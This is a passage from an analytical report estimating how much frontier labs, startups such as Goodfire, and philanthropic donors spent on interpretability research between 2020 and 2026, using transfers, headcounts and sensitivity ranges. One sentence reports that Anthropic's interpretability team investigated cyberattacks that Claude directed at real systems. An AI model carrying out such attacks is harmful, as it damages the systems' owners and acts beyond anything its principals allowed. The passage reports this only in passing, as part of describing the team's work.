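| Credit the final spender | $12 million (55%) | $6 million (27%) | $4 million (18%) | $22 million |
| Credit the first supplier | $15 million (68%) | $3 million (14%) | $4 million (18%) | $22 million |
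| Count the $3 million under both | $15 million (60%) | $6 million (24%) | $4 million (16%) | $25 million |

Crediting the first supplier halves the startup's share, although nobody does any more or less research. Counting the money under both is a mistake because it adds $3 million of research that never happened and lowers the foundation's share, even though the foundation had nothing to do with the deal.

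Crediting money to its first supplier suits a donor who wants to know how much research would stop if one payer withdrew, but it is hard to apply because most suppliers got their money from someone else. A month before Anthropic invested in Goodfire, it announced that it had raised $3.5 billion from investors, partly for mechanistic interpretability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*. If Goodfire's money from Anthropic is credited to Anthropic's investors, then nearly all startup spending would have to be credited to investors too, and startups would almost disappear from the comparison.

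Crediting the final spender requires fewer guesses and follows the OECD's practice of measuring research where it is carried out. But it hides one source's dependence on another. A startup funded entirely by one lab would still look like a separate source, so the comparison also needs a list of transfers.

Foundations mostly don't do research themselves, so the final spender of a grant is its recipient. The philanthropy column therefore contains what universities, nonprofits and individuals spend from grants.

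### Anthropic's stake in Goodfire

Anthropic put $1 million into Goodfire's $50 million round of April 2025, according to AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest*. In their announcements, neither Goodfire nor Menlo Ventures, which led the round, said how much Anthropic invested.

The accounts also disagree about how Anthropic's money reached Goodfire. AIM Research says it came through the Anthology Fund, the $100 million fund Anthropic and Menlo launched together. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) says that the fund had backed Goodfire's earlier seed round, and that Anthropic's April investment was its first direct investment in another company. Menlo is the better source here, since it runs the fund with Anthropic. Someone who combined the two accounts could easily count the single April investment twice.

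If the $1 million figure is right, it is too small to affect the comparison much. Spread over two to three years, it is $330,000 to $500,000 a year. At the 40% and 80% shares used for Goodfire, perhaps $130,000 to $400,000 of that would pay for interpretability, which is less than one average Anthropic employee costs.

Anthropic may have invested in Goodfire again in February 2026. Goodfire doesn't name Anthropic among the investors in that round, but its list ends with "and others".

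### Labs as Goodfire's customers

A lab can also pay a startup for work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will assess the company's models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some of them.

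The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, but the passage he quotes from OpenAI doesn't mention a fee, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI pays one.

The sum for 2026 is probably small in any case. Apollo Research, another of the four assessors, is sending six people for four months. If Goodfire also sent six people, starting in mid-November, they would do about 0.75 person-years of work by the end of the year. At the $500,000 per person per year assumed for Goodfire, that would cost under $0.4 million.

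OpenAI may not be the only such customer. Goodfire said when it raised its Series A that it was planning projects with frontier model developers, and by February 2026 it counted Microsoft among its partners. Again, there are no published prices.

Any fees these companies pay are revenue for Goodfire. An estimate based on Goodfire's staff and computing already includes the work those fees fund, so adding the fees to the labs' spending would count that work twice. The labs' column should include only their own costs, such as the time OpenAI's researchers spend working with Goodfire's.

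Goodfire's costs also stay in the startup column for all of 2026, because OpenAI didn't buy the company. According to Mowshowitz's account of the report in The Information, Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

### Donors who own shares

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million round in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. Anthropic named all three when it announced the round but didn't say how much each invested.

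Even if concern about AI safety motivated some of these investments, they differ from grants because the investors received shares they could sell later, perhaps for far more than they paid. Anthropic could also spend the money on anything, including training models. An estimate that listed Tallinn's investment as philanthropy and also included the salaries Anthropic paid with it would count the same money twice.

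Profits from the shares can still become philanthropy. If Tallinn sold some of his shares and gave the proceeds to an interpretability nonprofit, that money would count as philanthropy in the years the nonprofit spent it.

Schmidt's stake in Goodfire is an investment too, though Goodfire doesn't give its size. It is safer to classify each payment separately than to count everything Schmidt pays for as philanthropy, which would include part of a venture round in the philanthropic total.

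Some grants also come with help from a lab. Schmidt Sciences is funding Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, to test whether AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks. According to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences*, the support includes computing from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models. Kang's project isn't about interpretability, but an interpretability grant on the same terms would include a contribution from OpenAI that wouldn't appear in a list of cash grants.

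Money can also appear twice within philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's reported total of $21.29 million for one of its rounds includes a grant that Tallinn made to MIT on his own, so adding his personal giving to that total would count the grant twice. About $9.6 million of the round came through Lightspeed Grants, a philanthropic programme unconnected to Lightspeed Venture Partners, which led Goodfire's seed round.

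### Grants and fellowships from labs

In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on making superhuman AI systems safe. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* lists interpretability as one of three main research directions. Universities, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

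OpenAI published these terms before it chose any recipients, so they don't show how much interpretability researchers received. An equal split among the three main directions would give interpretability $3.3 million, nearly half the total of Open Philanthropy's named interpretability grants. But OpenAI didn't have to divide the money equally, and it also invited proposals on other subjects, such as honesty and resistance to attacks. The comparison therefore leaves these grants out.

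It is also unclear how much of the money was OpenAI's. The company says it launched the programme "in partnership with Eric Schmidt". An unnamed commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum page *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* says that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, another of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations. If so, OpenAI supplied at most $5 million. Anyone who credits money to its first supplier would have to rely on this comment or guess, but the split isn't needed for an estimate that credits the final spender.

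The AI Safety Fund mixes lab and philanthropic money in a similar way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with philanthropic partners in late 2023, and it has over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It supports AI safety research in general, including tests of what models can do, so only some of its grants, if any, would count as interpretability spending. An estimate should count those grants once, when the recipients spend them, and leave out what each company and donor paid into the fund.

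OpenAI also runs a fellowship. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that the program gives outside researchers a monthly stipend, computing and mentorship from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. About three-quarters of that period falls in 2026, so about three-quarters of the cost does too. If any fellows work on interpretability, their stipends count with the grants, because the fellows are independent researchers. The mentors' time and any computing on OpenAI's own machines count as lab spending.

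This treatment counts some lab money as philanthropy, which could overstate donors' importance, particularly if labs expand such programmes. The list of transfers should therefore show how much of the philanthropy column came from labs.

### People who move

Researchers also move between the three sources. Lee Sharkey was at Apollo Research when he and his colleagues published their review of open problems in January 2025. By April, Menlo Ventures listed him as part of Goodfire's team. If he moved at the end of March and worked full-time on interpretability all year, he would count as 0.25 FTE at Apollo and 0.75 at Goodfire. Adding up everyone who appeared on each team during 2025 would count him twice.

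The same review lists Jeff Wu under Anthropic, but according to a footnote he did the work before joining, so its cost shouldn't be counted as Anthropic's spending.

The cost of training stays with the source that paid for it, even after another source hires the trainee. If a grant pays for someone's training in 2024 and a lab hires them in 2025, the training counts as philanthropic spending in 2024 and the salary counts as lab spending from 2025. Otherwise, a training programme would seem to lose its funding when its graduates found jobs.

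Training can also start at a lab. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda thanks Anthropic's interpretability team for mentoring him during his time there, and says the research wouldn't have happened without it. Anthropic paid for that mentoring, and Google DeepMind pays for his current work.

Sometimes a donor and a lab pay for the same training. OpenAI researchers supervise trainees at MATS, a programme that runs largely on grants, and at least one of these researchers, Gabriel Wu, offers interpretability as a subject, according to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*. The trainees' costs belong under philanthropy and their mentors' pay under the lab. If the lab's headcount already includes the mentors, adding their hours separately would count them twice. The hours are few anyway, since four a week for twelve weeks comes to less than 0.03 FTE.

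Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* dates the $737,000 PAIR grant to September 2024. The yearly count of grants did not include it because its date was missing. Spread evenly over its two years, the grant adds about $0.12 million in 2024, $0.37 million in 2025 and $0.25 million in 2026. Part of this money pays for mentoring.

Papers can show that several funders supported the same people, but usually not how much each paid. Three researchers on *InterpBench* (2024), a set of models for testing interpretability methods, had grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and AI Safety Support, worked on the project through MATS, and used computing from the nonprofit FAR AI. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) acknowledges Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and several government programmes. Giving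 every funder full credit for such a paper would count the work once for each funder, and dividing the credit equally would be a guess.

### The rule for the comparison

The comparison counts money under the organisation that spends it on interpretability, in the year it is spent. It lists transfers beside the total but doesn't add them to it. The one exception is Leap Labs, a startup whose $425,000 in confirmed grants stays under philanthropy because moving it would hardly change either column.

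| Transfer | Published amount | Who spends it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, Moskovitz and Schmidt to Anthropic | Part of $124 million | Anthropic | From 2021 |
| OpenAI and Schmidt to outside researchers | $10 million offered, for all subjects | Grant recipients | Mostly from 2024 |
| Anthropic to Goodfire | $1 million, according to AIM Research | Goodfire | From 2025 |
| Schmidt to Goodfire | Part of $150 million | Goodfire | From 2026 |
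| OpenAI to its safety fellows | None | Fellows | September 2026 to February 2027 |
| OpenAI to Goodfire for its assessment | None, and possibly no payment | Goodfire | From November 2026 |

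## Comparing the three sources by headcount

Counting people avoids most of the problems that transfers of money cause. A researcher at Goodfire counts as one person at Goodfire, whether their salary comes from Anthropic, a customer or a venture capitalist. Counting people also doesn't require assuming how long a grant will last or what a stock award is worth.

Headcount is an imperfect measure of spending because one organisation may spend far more per person than another. If Open Philanthropy's $1,557,000 grant to Timaeus paid for the group's eight people for a year, each cost about $195,000. The average Anthropic employee costs about $1.28 million, mostly in stock. Spending on computing also differs, and the high estimate of Gemma Scope's computing cost is more than David Bau's entire two-year grant from 2024.

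Access to models may matter most. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into investigating unwanted behaviour, such as cyberattacks that Claude directed at real systems. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Unless Anthropic gave it access, a university group of any size couldn't look inside Claude to find out, and would have to study a model that anyone can download.

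### Anthropic's estimate of 50 positions

In April 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team estimated that mechanistic interpretability had "perhaps 50 full time positions". The team itself had 17 people, about a third of that total.

The estimate is one sentence in a hiring notice and doesn't list employers. If it includes all 17 people at Anthropic, the labs' share was at least 34%. The other 33 positions can't be divided between labs, startups, nonprofits and universities, but if Google DeepMind and OpenAI together held only eight of them, the labs' share was half.

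The figure also leaves out people who worked on interpretability part-time, such as professors with other projects. It may leave out doctoral students, if the team didn't count a doctorate as a position. It also leaves out trainees. MATS says that Neel Nanda has about 50 former trainees from its programme, as many people as the estimate for the whole field. But at twelve weeks each, they would total only about 12 FTEs, spread over several years.

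The estimate uses the narrow definition as well, so researchers who mainly built probes in 2024 were probably not among the 50.

### McAleese's count for 2025

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025) gives a more detailed count. It lists 70 organisations that work on technical AI safety and estimates the FTEs at each. The 67 that were still active had 604 FTEs. McAleese put each organisation in one category, and the ten in the interpretability category had 122 FTEs, a fifth of the active total.

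| Organisation | FTEs | Legal form | Counted here as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | Company | Lab |
| Goodfire | 29 | Public benefit corporation | Startup |
| Transluce | 15 | Nonprofit | Nonprofit or university |
| David Bau's group | 12 | Part of Northeastern University | Nonprofit or university |
| Timaeus | 8 | Nonprofit | Nonprofit or university |
| Max Tegmark's group | 5 | Part of MIT | Nonprofit or university |
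| Tilde | 5 | Venture-backed company | Startup |
| Guide Labs | 4 | Company | Startup |
| Simplex | 2 | Unconfirmed | Nonprofit or university |
| Decode Research | 2 | Nonprofit | Nonprofit or university |

On these figures, the three sources are almost equal. Labs have 40 FTEs (33%), startups have 38 (31%), and nonprofits and universities have 44 (36%). Moving Simplex to the startups would change each share by less than two percentage points.

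The total is more than twice Anthropic's estimate from 17 months earlier. Some of the difference is surely real growth, since 57 of the 122 FTEs were at organisations founded in 2024, and Goodfire didn't exist until that June. But McAleese's category also includes non-mechanistic work, so the two totals don't give a reliable growth rate.

McAleese estimated each organisation's headcount from its team page, LinkedIn, its published work and the people associated with that work. Each number was "an intuitive guess based on this information". For the labs, the guesses relied partly on research agendas and publications, which are a poor guide to staff numbers.

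The dataset shouldn't be used for earlier years, because McAleese drew its growth curves by assuming that every organisation had always been its current size. That would give Anthropic 40 interpretability researchers in 2021, although its team had at most 7 at the start of 2023. When a reader objected that the total for 2015 looked too high, McAleese agreed and suggested that it might be more realistic to assume organisations start with one person and grow steadily.

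### One label per organisation

The near-tie depends on each organisation having only one category. All 40 of the safety staff McAleese counted at Anthropic are listed under interpretability, while Google DeepMind's 30 are under "Misc technical AI safety research" and OpenAI's 15 are under "LLM safety".

None of these labels describes a whole company. Anthropic's *Research* page lists separate teams for alignment, red-teaming and the effects of AI on society. Google DeepMind has Nanda's team, and OpenAI has an interpretability team led by Dan Mossing, according to the MATS profile *Dan Mossing*, which doesn't give the team's size.

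The labs' share of interpretability staff depends heavily on how each lab is labeled. It would have been zero if McAleese had put Anthropic under "LLM safety" too, and 51% if all three labs had been under interpretability.

A better method is to estimate each lab's interpretability team separately. If Anthropic's team of 17 kept hiring ten people a year after April 2024, and nobody left, it had about 31 by September 2025. McAleese's count of 40, which was meant to cover all of Anthropic's technical safety staff, may therefore be fairly close to the size of the interpretability team alone. If so, the count missed many of the company's other safety researchers.

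*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* has eight authors, which is a rough minimum for the size of Google DeepMind's team in late 2025. There is no similar evidence for OpenAI. The middle estimate below assumes that a third of the safety staff McAleese counted at each of these two labs worked on interpretability, and the high estimate assumes two-thirds. The low estimate uses only the published count of 17 for Anthropic and the eight authors for Google DeepMind, so it is certainly too low for OpenAI and probably too low for Anthropic.

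| Estimate for September 2025 | Labs | Startups | Nonprofits and universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's labels | 40 (33%) | 38 (31%) | 44 (36%) |
| Low: Anthropic 17, DeepMind 8, OpenAI 0 | 25 (23%) | 38 (36%) | 44 (41%) |
| Middle: Anthropic 31, DeepMind 10, OpenAI 5 | 46 (36%) | 38 (30%) | 44 (34%) |
| High: Anthropic 40, DeepMind 20, OpenAI 10 | 70 (46%) | 38 (25%) | 44 (29%) |
| Middle, plus 20 people at omitted groups | 46 (31%) | 38 (26%) | 64 (43%) |

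The middle estimate gives shares fairly close to the original ones because subtracting nine people from Anthropic's headcount offsets more than half of the 15 added at the other two labs. This is a coincidence and doesn't validate the original method.

The last row deals with the same problem outside the labs. Of the six groups that received Open Philanthropy grants with "interpretability" in the title, only Bau's is in McAleese's interpretability category. McAleese puts EleutherAI under "LLM safety", with five FTEs. The list doesn't include Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas's group at Harvard, Christopher Potts's at Stanford, PAIR or Leap Labs. Adding EleutherAI's five people and an assumed five each for Harvard, Stanford and PAIR makes nonprofits and universities clearly the largest of the three sources.

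The share of interpretability researchers who work at nonprofits and universities probably overstates the share that donors pay for, because universities and governments also fund some of these researchers. The grants found for 2025 total $2.0 million on the strict count and $5.5 million on the loose one. At $200,000 per person, they would support 10 to 28 people, well below even the 44 in McAleese's data. Either the grant counts miss a lot of money or other funders pay many of the salaries, and probably both are true.

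### Whether the count missed lab staff

Several readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought its numbers for the labs were too low. One believed Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people rather than 30. Another was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small and asked what the criteria were.

McAleese replied that the count covered teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, such as DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He accepted that he could be underestimating labs that had grown quickly, and that the method could miss many people who work on safety only some of the time.

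A third reader noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were consistently higher than the old ones. The reader suspected that McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, and that the 2025 figure might therefore also be too low, by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that he had added more organisations and had also stopped assuming that each one started with a single person. The second change automatically raises the figures for early years, so the revisions are weaker evidence of missing people than they seem.

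Undercounting every organisation by the same proportion wouldn't change the shares. The labs' share would be too low only if McAleese missed proportionally more people there than elsewhere, and he did miss some elsewhere. He listed the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, with 10 FTEs, but a researcher there put the true number at about 18.

The gap at the labs may be larger. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. McAleese's figure for the first three is 85, and xAI doesn't account for the difference because its team reportedly had two or three people. For OpenAI alone, Mentat gives roughly 200, compared with McAleese's 15.

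Much of this difference could come from the definition of safety work. Mentat notes that Olson's count leaves "safety" undefined, and that policy staff and content moderators have very different jobs from alignment researchers. OpenAI's 200 may include many people whom McAleese would have deliberately excluded.

Startups, nonprofits and universities have 82 interpretability FTEs between them in McAleese's data, so the labs would need at least 83 to have a majority. On McAleese's figures, nearly every safety researcher at the three labs would have to work on interpretability, which is implausible, but on Olson's figures, fewer than a quarter would be enough. A lab majority in 2025 is therefore quite possible, but it requires either much larger interpretability teams than in the middle estimate or many people doing interpretability work on other teams.

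### Headcounts for 2026

There doesn't seem to be a similar count for 2026. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), an online guide updated in February, puts the total at "~500+ researchers", but doesn't explain where the number comes from or who it includes. That is about four times McAleese's 122. It could be right if it includes students and everyone who has recently written an interpretability paper, but the total can't be divided between the three sources.

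Updating the 2025 figures where newer ones exist is the best available option. Fifty people is a reasonable assumption for Anthropic. For Goodfire, the table uses TrueUp's figure of 40 employees, 11 more than McAleese's.

| Estimate for 2026 | Labs | Startups | Nonprofits and universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 50, Goodfire 40, others as in the 2025 middle estimate | 65 (41%) | 49 (31%) | 44 (28%) |
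| The same, with nonprofits and universities growing by 21% | 65 (39%) | 49 (29%) | 53 (32%) |
| The same as the first row, with Anthropic at 110 | 125 (57%) | 49 (22%) | 44 (20%) |

The first row reuses the 2025 headcount for nonprofits and universities, because nobody has published a new one, and shows their share falling from 34% in 2025 to 28%. If their headcount had grown by 21%, the annual rate McAleese found for technical AI safety staff as a whole, most of that decline would disappear. Their actual growth could be faster, because Coefficient Giving has greatly increased its AI safety grants.

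Goodfire's 40 employees include people in sales and administration. If 30 of them do research, the startup count falls to 39 FTEs, or 26% of the total in the first row.

The comparison depends most on the size of Anthropic's team. The figure of 110 is based on the assumption that the team grew as fast as the rest of the company, but it probably grew more slowly. Even so, the labs would make up half of the total in the first row if Anthropic's team had 78 people and the teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had not grown.

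All of these estimates use the broad definition of interpretability, and the narrow one would exclude more lab staff now than in 2024. Lindsey writes that over the past year Anthropic's team has shifted towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. If half the people at each of these two labs no longer count as mechanistic researchers, the labs' total in the first row drops from 65 to 35, and their share from 41% to 27%. A fair count would have to apply the same test to Goodfire, whose work on training models and on biology might not pass either.

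## Comparing the three sources by annual spending, 2020 to 2026

On the central headcount estimate for 2026, frontier labs employ about 40% of the people who work on interpretability but account for about 57% of the spending, because a lab researcher costs roughly three times as much as one at a university or nonprofit. Startups account for about 30% of the spending and philanthropy for 13%.

These estimates count only cash, except that the high estimates for labs in 2023–2024 and 2026 include stock. The central estimates leave stock out so that labs and startups are treated alike, since Goodfire's stock has no published value. Each person at a lab is assumed to cost $600,000 a year, the figure McAleese used in 2023 and close to the $560,000 that Anthropic's 2026 accounts imply without stock. Research computing adds a quarter of that in the central estimates.

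### The combined table

Each entry is average annual spending over the period, in millions of dollars. A "published" entry would be a figure from an organisation that spent the money. A "derived" entry comes from public records and involves no guesses except about the timing of payments. An "assumed" entry involves at least one guess about something other than timing, such as the size of a team.

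| Period | Source | Low | Central | High | Central share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2021 | Philanthropy | 0 (derived) | 1 (assumed) | 2 (assumed) | 20% |
| 2020 to 2021 | Labs | 2 (assumed) | 4 (assumed) | 12 (assumed) | 80% |
| 2020 to 2021 | Startups | 0 (derived) | 0 (derived) | 0 (derived) | 0% |
| 2023 to 2024 | Philanthropy | 1 (derived) | 4 (assumed) | 9 (assumed) | 16% |
| 2023 to 2024 | Labs | 10 (assumed) | 20 (assumed) | 72 (assumed) | 80% |
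| 2023 to 2024 | Startups | 0.5 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 5 (assumed) | 4% |
| 2026 | Philanthropy | 2 (derived) | 11 (assumed) | 23 (assumed) | 13% |
| 2026 | Labs | 25 (assumed) | 49 (assumed) | 284 (assumed) | 57% |
| 2026 | Startups | 7 (assumed) | 26 (assumed) | 68 (assumed) | 30% |

None of the 27 entries is a published figure. Six are derived, and each is either zero or a tally of named grants that certainly leaves out some spending.

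### Olah's group at OpenAI and its move to Anthropic

In 2020 the main lab team was Chris Olah's Clarity Team at OpenAI. In a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) names four other members: Ludwig Schubert, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov. *Zoom In* (Goh, Petrov, Carter and colleagues, 2020), the article that launched the group's research on circuits, has six authors at OpenAI. They are these five and Shan Carter, whom Olah thanks in the talk among "friends at other orgs". A forum post about *Zoom In* describes its authors as the Clarity team, so the group had five or six people, depending on whether Carter counts.

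Someone could easily get a much bigger number from the same talk. According to Olah, about ten researchers at several institutions were working on circuits projects. The project's online chat channel had about 20 active participants and more than 300 members.

Five people at $600,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or just under $4 million with computing. Computing was probably cheap in 2020 because the group mostly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, which is tiny compared with a modern language model.

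OpenAI (2020) announced Dario Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020, and Olah left the same month to help start Anthropic. Most interpretability research at OpenAI then stopped. The move shifted spending from one lab to another without necessarily increasing it, so counting the group at both labs in 2021 would count the same spending twice. Amodei writes that Anthropic turned from image models to language models and spent part of 2021 building the mathematics and software to study them.

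In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said Anthropic had 17 people. Anthropic's interpretability team alone also had 17 people in April 2024, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

Olah also said that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on its computing cluster. If it spent $20 million, an equal split among 17 people would be about $1.2 million each, or $6 million for the five interpretability researchers, twice their pay. That estimate is probably far too high, because Anthropic needed the cluster to train large models, while the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, compared with hundreds of billions in the biggest language models.

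The high estimate of $12 million still allows for heavy computing, since it assumes that labs spent as much on computing as on pay. It also assumes ten people, as if labs employed everyone Olah counted as working on circuits projects. The low estimate of $2 million assumes five people at $400,000 each and no computing. Even five people may overstate the time spent on research after the move, because 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's researchers were keeping the cluster running themselves.

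The central estimate for philanthropy is a quarter of Redwood Research's 2021 grant, averaged over two years. The search found no named interpretability grants in either year.

### Philanthropy's strongest year

The table omits 2022, when philanthropic spending was probably highest relative to the labs' spending. The loose count of grants for that year is $4.3 million, mostly general support for Redwood and the pooled award. Anthropic's interpretability team had at most seven people and would have cost up to about $5.3 million, including computing.

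OpenAI had little interpretability research left at that point. Google DeepMind had a team by early 2023, when Neel Nanda was about to leave independent research to join it (Filan, 2023). Nobody seems to have published the team's size. If the team was small, donors may have paid for 40% or more of the interpretability research in 2022.

The comparison for 2022 depends heavily on how much of Redwood's general support is counted as interpretability spending. At 10%, philanthropy's total falls to $2.7 million, about half of Anthropic's. At 50%, it rises to $7 million, more than Anthropic spent. Redwood did some of the best-known interpretability research that year, so 10% seems too low.

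### Growth at the labs from 2023

From 2023, the labs outspent philanthropy and startups by a growing margin. Anthropic's interpretability team grew by ten people that year. If it kept hiring at the same pace, it averaged about 16 people over 2023 and 2024.

OpenAI also resumed interpretability work. In *William S's Shortform*, William S describes managing a team of four there that tried to understand features in language models and released a tool called "transformer debugger". He resigned in February 2024. Counting him separately from the team would make five people, and the central estimate assumes another five at DeepMind. Adding Anthropic's 16 gives 26 people, costing about $20 million a year including computing.

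The low estimate of $10 million uses 12 people at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and none at DeepMind, which is certainly too few. The high estimate assumes 20 people at each lab and doubles their cost to cover computing and stock. Heavy computing is more plausible here than in 2020 because, as Amodei notes, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one of its commercial models by 2024.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* lists 27 authors for Anthropic's March 2025 paper on tracing circuits in language models. A team of 17 in April 2024 that added ten people a year would have had about 26 by then. The match is some evidence that Anthropic kept hiring at about that rate, although author lists are only a rough guide to team size.

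More labs now work on interpretability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every frontier lab has a team dedicated to figuring out what its own AI is doing. Some of those teams may study only behaviour, so the central estimate for 2026 includes only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If two other labs had five interpretability researchers each, they would add $7.5 million and raise the labs' share from 57% to 60%.

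### Venture money from 2024

Startups spent almost nothing on interpretability before Goodfire. The $1 million a year for 2023 and 2024 is mostly Conjecture's spending, plus a few months of Goodfire's seed money.

The central estimate of startup spending in 2026 is $26 million. Combined annual spending by the three sources rose by $61 million between 2023–2024 and 2026, and startups account for $25 million of that increase. Their gain in share came mainly from the labs, whose share fell even though their spending more than doubled.

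Philanthropic spending appears to have almost tripled over the same period, from $4 million to $11 million, but most of this increase rests on two assumptions. Identified grants account for $4.6 million of the 2026 figure. Another $4 million is based on the assumption that interpretability received a fifth of Open Philanthropy's $40 million competition in 2025, spread over two years. The remaining $2.5 million is based on the assumption that interpretability gets 1% of the $1 billion Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026, and that grantees spend a quarter of this before the year ends. If both assumptions are wrong and there are no other grants, philanthropic spending has barely grown since 2023.

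The headcount provides a rough check on the $11 million. Its 44 people at nonprofits and universities would cost about $9 million at $200,000 each. Universities and governments pay for some of them, but the headcount also omits several groups that donors fund, so $11 million is possible.

### How wide each share could be

These are the inputs for 2026.

| Source | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
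| Philanthropy | Named grants only | General support at 25%, plus the two assumptions above | General support at 50%, both assumptions doubled, and $3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Labs | 39 people, with computing at 5% of cash pay | 65 people, with computing at 25% | 140 people, with $830,000 of stock each and computing equal to cash pay |
| Startups | 40% of Goodfire's costs, with 40 staff at $300,000 each and half as much again for computing | 60% of $38 million at Goodfire, plus $3 million at Tilde | 80% of $75 million at Goodfire, plus $8 million at Tilde and Guide Labs |

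Dividing philanthropy's low estimate by the sum of the low estimates, and its high estimate by the sum of the high ones, gives a misleading range for its share because it assumes that all three sources are at their low estimates together or at their high estimates together. Both calculations give 6% (2 ÷ 34 and 23 ÷ 375), which would suggest that philanthropy's share is known almost exactly, but the central estimates put it at 13%.

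An honest range has to allow one source to be low while the others are high:

lowest share = source's low ÷ (source's low + the others' highs)

highest share = source's high ÷ (source's high + the others' lows)

For 2026 the full calculation is:

| Source | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | 2 ÷ (2 + 284 + 68) = 0.6% | 23 ÷ (23 + 25 + 7) = 42% |
| Labs | 25 ÷ (25 + 23 + 68) = 22% | 284 ÷ (284 + 2 + 7) = 97% |
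| Startups | 7 ÷ (7 + 23 + 284) = 2% | 68 ÷ (68 + 2 + 25) = 72% |

Under the same rule, labs account for 42% to 98% of spending in 2023–2024, and philanthropy accounts for 1% to 46%. In 2020–2021, labs account for 50% to 100%.

The ends of these ranges are very unlikely. Labs reach 97% only if their teams are at their largest, stock counts in full, and the other two sources are at their smallest. Some of the errors should also be correlated. If interpretability researchers earn more than these estimates assume, Anthropic and Goodfire both spend more than estimated, and the shares change less than the dollar amounts.

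### Changing one input at a time

The next table shows which guesses matter most by changing one input at a time from the central estimates for 2026. The percentages are listed in the same order as the values tried.

| Input | Values tried | Philanthropy | Labs | Startups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Central estimates | 13% | 57% | 30% |
| General support counted | 10% to 50% | 11% to 16% | 58% to 55% | 31% to 29% |
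| People at labs | 39 to 140 | 17% to 8% | 44% to 74% | 39% to 18% |
| Cost per person at labs | $400,000 to $1.43 million | 15% to 8% | 49% to 74% | 36% to 19% |
| Computing at labs | 5% to 100% of cash pay | 14% to 10% | 53% to 68% | 33% to 23% |
| Life of Goodfire's Series B | Five years to two years | 14% to 10% | 60% to 45% | 26% to 44% |

The estimated shares depend most on the size of the lab teams. The labs' share rises by 30 percentage points when their assumed total headcount goes from 39 to 140. Nearly all of that difference comes from Anthropic, whose team is assumed to be 27 people in the low case and 110 in the high case. A current headcount from Anthropic would improve the comparison more than further work on grants.

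Cost per person comes next, at about 24 points, mainly because of stock. The $1.43 million figure includes stock for the labs but not for Goodfire, so it probably overstates the labs' advantage.

General support was the largest source of uncertainty in the grant counts, but it has little effect on this comparison. Raising the general-support assumption from 10% to 50% changes philanthropy's share by five percentage points and the labs' share by three.

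The upper value in the computing row may be too low, because it comes from the Gemma Scope projects, which studied small models. If interpretability instead used 1% of Anthropic's computing, or about $250 million a year, labs would account for roughly 89% of the total, though the 1% is a guess.

The central estimate of Goodfire's spending, $38 million a year, is based on its staff and computing. At that rate, its $150 million round would last about four years. The last row instead spreads the round evenly over time. If the round lasts only two years, startups spend almost as much on interpretability as labs do, $48 million compared with $49 million.

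The order of labs, startups and philanthropy can change only if at least two assumptions change at once. If Goodfire's round lasts two years and 80% of the money goes to interpretability, startups spend $63 million and overtake the labs. Philanthropy can overtake startups if grants are near their high estimate and Goodfire's spending is near its low one.

Labs spend more than philanthropy in every combination of the 2026 estimates, and this is the only ranking that always holds. The margin is small when the low estimate for labs, $25 million, is compared with the high estimate for philanthropy, $23 million. Raising interpretability's share of Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments from 2% to 3% in the high case would reverse this order. The same comparison puts labs ahead in 2023–2024, by $10 million to $9 million. The two estimates are equal for 2020–2021, and philanthropy might have spent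 more in 2022.

### Published totals for the whole field

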